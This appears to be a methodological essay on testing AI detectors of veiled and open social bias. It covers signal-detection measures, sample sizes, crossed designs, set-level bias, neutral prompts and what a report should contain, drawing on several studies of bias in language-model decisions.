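Suppose two detectors each judge 300 claims in all four versions, or 1,200 texts. Suppose also that both do equally well on open texts, and that the share of biased texts each one catches is 10 percentage points lower when the bias is veiled.

| Detector | Texts | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Open | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.68 | 0.00 |
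| A | Veiled | 210 of 300 (70%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| B | Veiled | 210 of 300 (70%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.05 | 0.00 |

For detector A on veiled texts, d′ = z(70%) − z(12%) = 0.524 + 1.175 = 1.70, almost the same as on open texts. A therefore separates biased from unbiased texts about equally well in both conditions, but it flags veiled texts less readily. For detector B on veiled texts, d′ = 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05. B separates biased from unbiased texts less well than it did on open texts, because it both misses veiled prejudice and flags innocent remarks.

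A test with no unbiased veiled texts would give A and B identical results, even though they need different remedies. If a new prompt lowered A's threshold enough to catch 80% of the veiled biased texts, its false alarm rate on veiled texts would rise from 12% to about 20%, the rate it had on open texts before the change. Lowering B's threshold to catch the same share would raise its false alarm rate on veiled texts from 30% to 42%, so B needs better background knowledge, better examples or more training instead. The new prompt has a drawback even for A, because it would also raise the false alarm rate on open texts from 20% to 30%.

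A's threshold does not have to change between the rows. Veiled wording may make all texts, biased or not, seem less suspicious, which has the same effect on the rates as a change in threshold.

### How many texts the test needs

The number of texts needed to distinguish two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For hit rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 biased texts in each condition.

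Those texts have to be independent, so asking about the same text ten times, or changing only the patient's name each time, doesn't count as testing ten texts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,880 scored responses, but they came from only six medical cases. Its results on opioid decisions can't rule out differences of 20 percentage points between groups.

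The crossed design can reduce the number of claims needed because it uses the same claims in both rows. That number then depends on how often the verdict changes between a claim's two versions. If a detector catches 15% of the claims only in their open version and 5% only in their veiled version, the difference is still 10 points, and the verdict changes for 20% of the claims. The calculation becomes 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.10²) / 0.10², or about 150 claims.

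Showing that d′ has fallen takes more texts than showing that the hit rate has fallen, because the change in d′ depends on four rates, each with its own sampling error. If the false alarm rate is 20% in both rows and the hit rate falls from 80% to 70%, d′ drops by 0.32. Detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 610 texts in each of the four cells if all the texts are independent. A test with 290 texts per cell could therefore detect the lower hit rate but would often miss the drop in d′. Adding texts also doesn't reduce uncertainty about the effect of the prompt, which can only be estimated by testing several prompts.

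### Bias that appears only across a set

The crossed design can't reveal a bias that appears only across many texts. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) cites a study of feedback for medical students in which evaluations of women were more likely to include words about family and children. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) cites earlier research in which models wrote negative text more often about accountants than about bakers.

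To test for this kind of bias, researchers can give the detector a whole set of texts and ask whether the set treats groups differently. Suppose a manager writes 20 reviews of successful employees, 10 women and 10 men. Ten reviews credit the person's talent and ten credit help from colleagues. In the biased version of the set, eight of the ten "help" reviews are about women, compared with five in the unbiased version. Only the names and pronouns differ between the versions, so no single review is evidence of bias.

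The skew has to be large enough that chance would rarely produce it. If someone assigned the names at random, at least eight of the ten "help" reviews would go to the same gender 2.3% of the time, and at least seven would do so 18% of the time. A detector that does not flag a seven-to-three split may therefore be correct. Researchers who want to test weaker patterns need larger sets of reviews.

Test designers also need to check that the biased and unbiased sets differ as intended. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) measures differences in peer reviews by how well a classifier can predict an author's group from the text. The same check should work here with names and pronouns removed. A classifier should predict gender better than chance in the biased sets but not in the unbiased ones.

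*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested models' own decisions about people, but several parts of its method would suit tests of detectors. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence of how the models treat race.

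To get informative answers, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications. Across the sets, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. They also used two controls:

- placebo sets with the same structure but no racial difference, to estimate how often the method finds an effect that isn't there
- planted disparities of known size, to see whether the method finds an effect that is there

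The method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and a planted difference of 0.10 as 0.08, but it couldn't distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect measured, so a test with sets of reviews should shuffle them.

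They also nearly mistook a confound for racial bias. When they reworded the instructions, a racial gap of −0.32 seemed to appear, but the names associated with Black people had ended up on weaker applications. On shared applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. Collecting implicit and explicit texts separately creates the same confound, and it occurred here even though the study was designed to prevent it.

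According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test that uses only names can't separate race from class, familiarity or whether a name sounds foreign. In the pain study, one model's lower ratings for White men came from a single name, Greg Baker, while the second White male name received ratings similar to those for the other groups. Using several names per group makes it easier to spot when a single name causes the difference.

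The layout of a set affects whether people notice discrimination, so it may affect models too. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, people judged salaries and qualifications in ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily noticed when the better-qualified gender earned less within a department. They found discrimination harder to detect when the better-qualified gender earned more, but not as much more as its qualifications warranted. *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that people's judgments also depend on whether they see the accepted or the rejected candidates. If 50 men and 10 women apply for a job and half of each group succeed, a list of the 25 men and 5 women accepted may look discriminatory to someone who forgets that more men applied. Sets about selection should therefore include both accepted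 and rejected candidates.

### Questions that don't mention bias

Asking "Is this text biased?" tells the detector what to look for. In a separate conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models sets of requests from earlier conversations and asked what each set had been for. Given multiple-choice options, the models labeled 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no racial comparison. When the models had to answer in their own words, the figure was 2%, so most of their multiple-choice answers evidently came from the options.

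Each text in the crossed design should therefore also appear with a neutral request, such as "Please suggest changes to this message before I send it." A hit is a reply that objects to the biased remark, and a false alarm is a reply that finds prejudice in the matched unbiased text. Researchers can then calculate d′ as before. The hit rate will probably be lower than with a direct question, and comparing d′ for the two kinds of request will show whether the drop only reflects the model's greater reluctance to raise the subject.

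Researchers can also ask a model for a decision and check whether biased wording changes it. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Some versions were neutral, while others contained up to 21 phrases that cast doubt on, blamed or disparaged the patient. The models chose one of four treatment plans, and the question didn't mention bias. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted decisions towards less intensive care, and adding more increased the effect.

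Some of the paired phrases differ in more than tone. In one pair, the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone" in one version and "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral one. Another pair contrasts "poor effort" in a movement test with movement "limited by discomfort". A careful doctor might treat these patients differently on the facts alone. The experiment also used only one basic story per disease, which the researchers varied by changing the patient's name, age and other details. The shift in decisions is probably real, since it appeared in all nine models, but the changed facts may explain part of its size.

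Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language but still respond to it. They base this on finding that having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less than having it reason at length. But they didn't ask the models to identify the stigmatizing phrases, and a model could recognize every phrase and still write a poor replacement.

A changed decision shows that the wording influenced the model, but a decision may also stay the same because the model detected the bias and disregarded it. To separate recognition from influence, researchers would have to ask the same model for a treatment decision in one conversation and whether the language is biased in another. They would also need to run the unchanged notes more than once, because in the pain study, changing a patient's identity altered the opioid decision about as often as repeating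 the same question did. Adding irrelevant details to the notes, like the neutral traits that Vedula and colleagues used, would show whether any extra wording shifts the decision.

### What a report should contain

Readers can't separate these effects unless the researchers publish more than a score. A report on a detector should include:

- the full text of every prompt, with its examples, the model's settings and the rule for interpreting answers
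- the exact model version and the dates of the test
- the number of hits and false alarms for open and veiled texts separately, and the number of refusals
- every annotator's vote on every text, and some information about who the annotators were
- the sources of the texts, the instructions for rewriting them, and the number that failed each check
- the reason for the sample size, and the uncertainty over both items and prompts

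Several of these items overlap with the checklist by Bean and colleagues, who also recommend keeping part of the test private so that researchers can later check whether a model has seen the published part.

Readers are likely to disagree more about veiled texts, which lowers the best score a detector can be expected to reach on them. One reader may take "If there's no rush" as a remark about Margaret's age, while another takes it as ordinary planning. The votes let researchers compare open and veiled texts with similar levels of reader agreement.

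Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the score for each one. They should sample whole claims, keeping each claim's four texts together, because the verdicts on those texts aren't independent. They should also sample the prompts at random.

### Costs and degrees of explicitness

With 300 claims and five readers per text, the crossed design needs 6,000 human judgments. If rewrites succeed at the rate Zhao, Patwa and colleagues report, producing 300 veiled claims requires 800 originals. If the matched unbiased texts fail as often, and independently, it requires more than 2,100 originals. Repairing failed rewrites by hand would probably take less work. Running the detector with ten prompts adds only 12,000 short requests, so the main expense is people's time.

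Matched texts are also somewhat artificial. Real insinuations come with a history between the people involved, which a two-sentence message about Margaret lacks. Researchers should therefore check results from the crossed design against a smaller random sample of real texts, which gives them less control but shows how the detector performs in use.

Researchers can match implicit and explicit texts on length, but not on whether the reader must infer an unstated claim, because that inference is what makes a text implicit. It is less clear whether they should match them on ambiguity, because many veiled remarks rely on it to let the speaker deny the prejudice. If researchers keep only remarks that every reader recognises as biased, they test only the most obvious kind of implicit bias.

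Explicitness is also a matter of degree. Wang, Zhu and colleagues asked ten people to each rank five groups of four sentences, with each group on the same topic, from most explicit to most implicit. Their average agreement with the intended order ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match. Swapping two neighbouring sentences lowers tau to 0.67, so most people got the order right or nearly right. The automatic measure averaged 0.73 on one half of the groups and 0.80 on the other, within the range of the human results.

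That measure may have learned to treat machine-written or short sentences as explicit, because some of the explicit sentences in its training data came from GPT-3.5. It gave low implicitness scores to ToxiGen, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote. Those scores could mean that language models are poor at writing implicit text, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest, or that the measure scores their style as explicit.

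They also sorted hateful texts by implicitness score and found that GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's moderation tool generally caught fewer as the scores rose. All the texts were hateful, so the trend could come from a threshold shift, a loss of discriminability or both. A crossed design with four levels of explicitness could separate these explanations and show whether detection declines steadily or drops suddenly at one level. It would need eight texts per claim instead of four, and readers would have to confirm the order of the levels for each claim.
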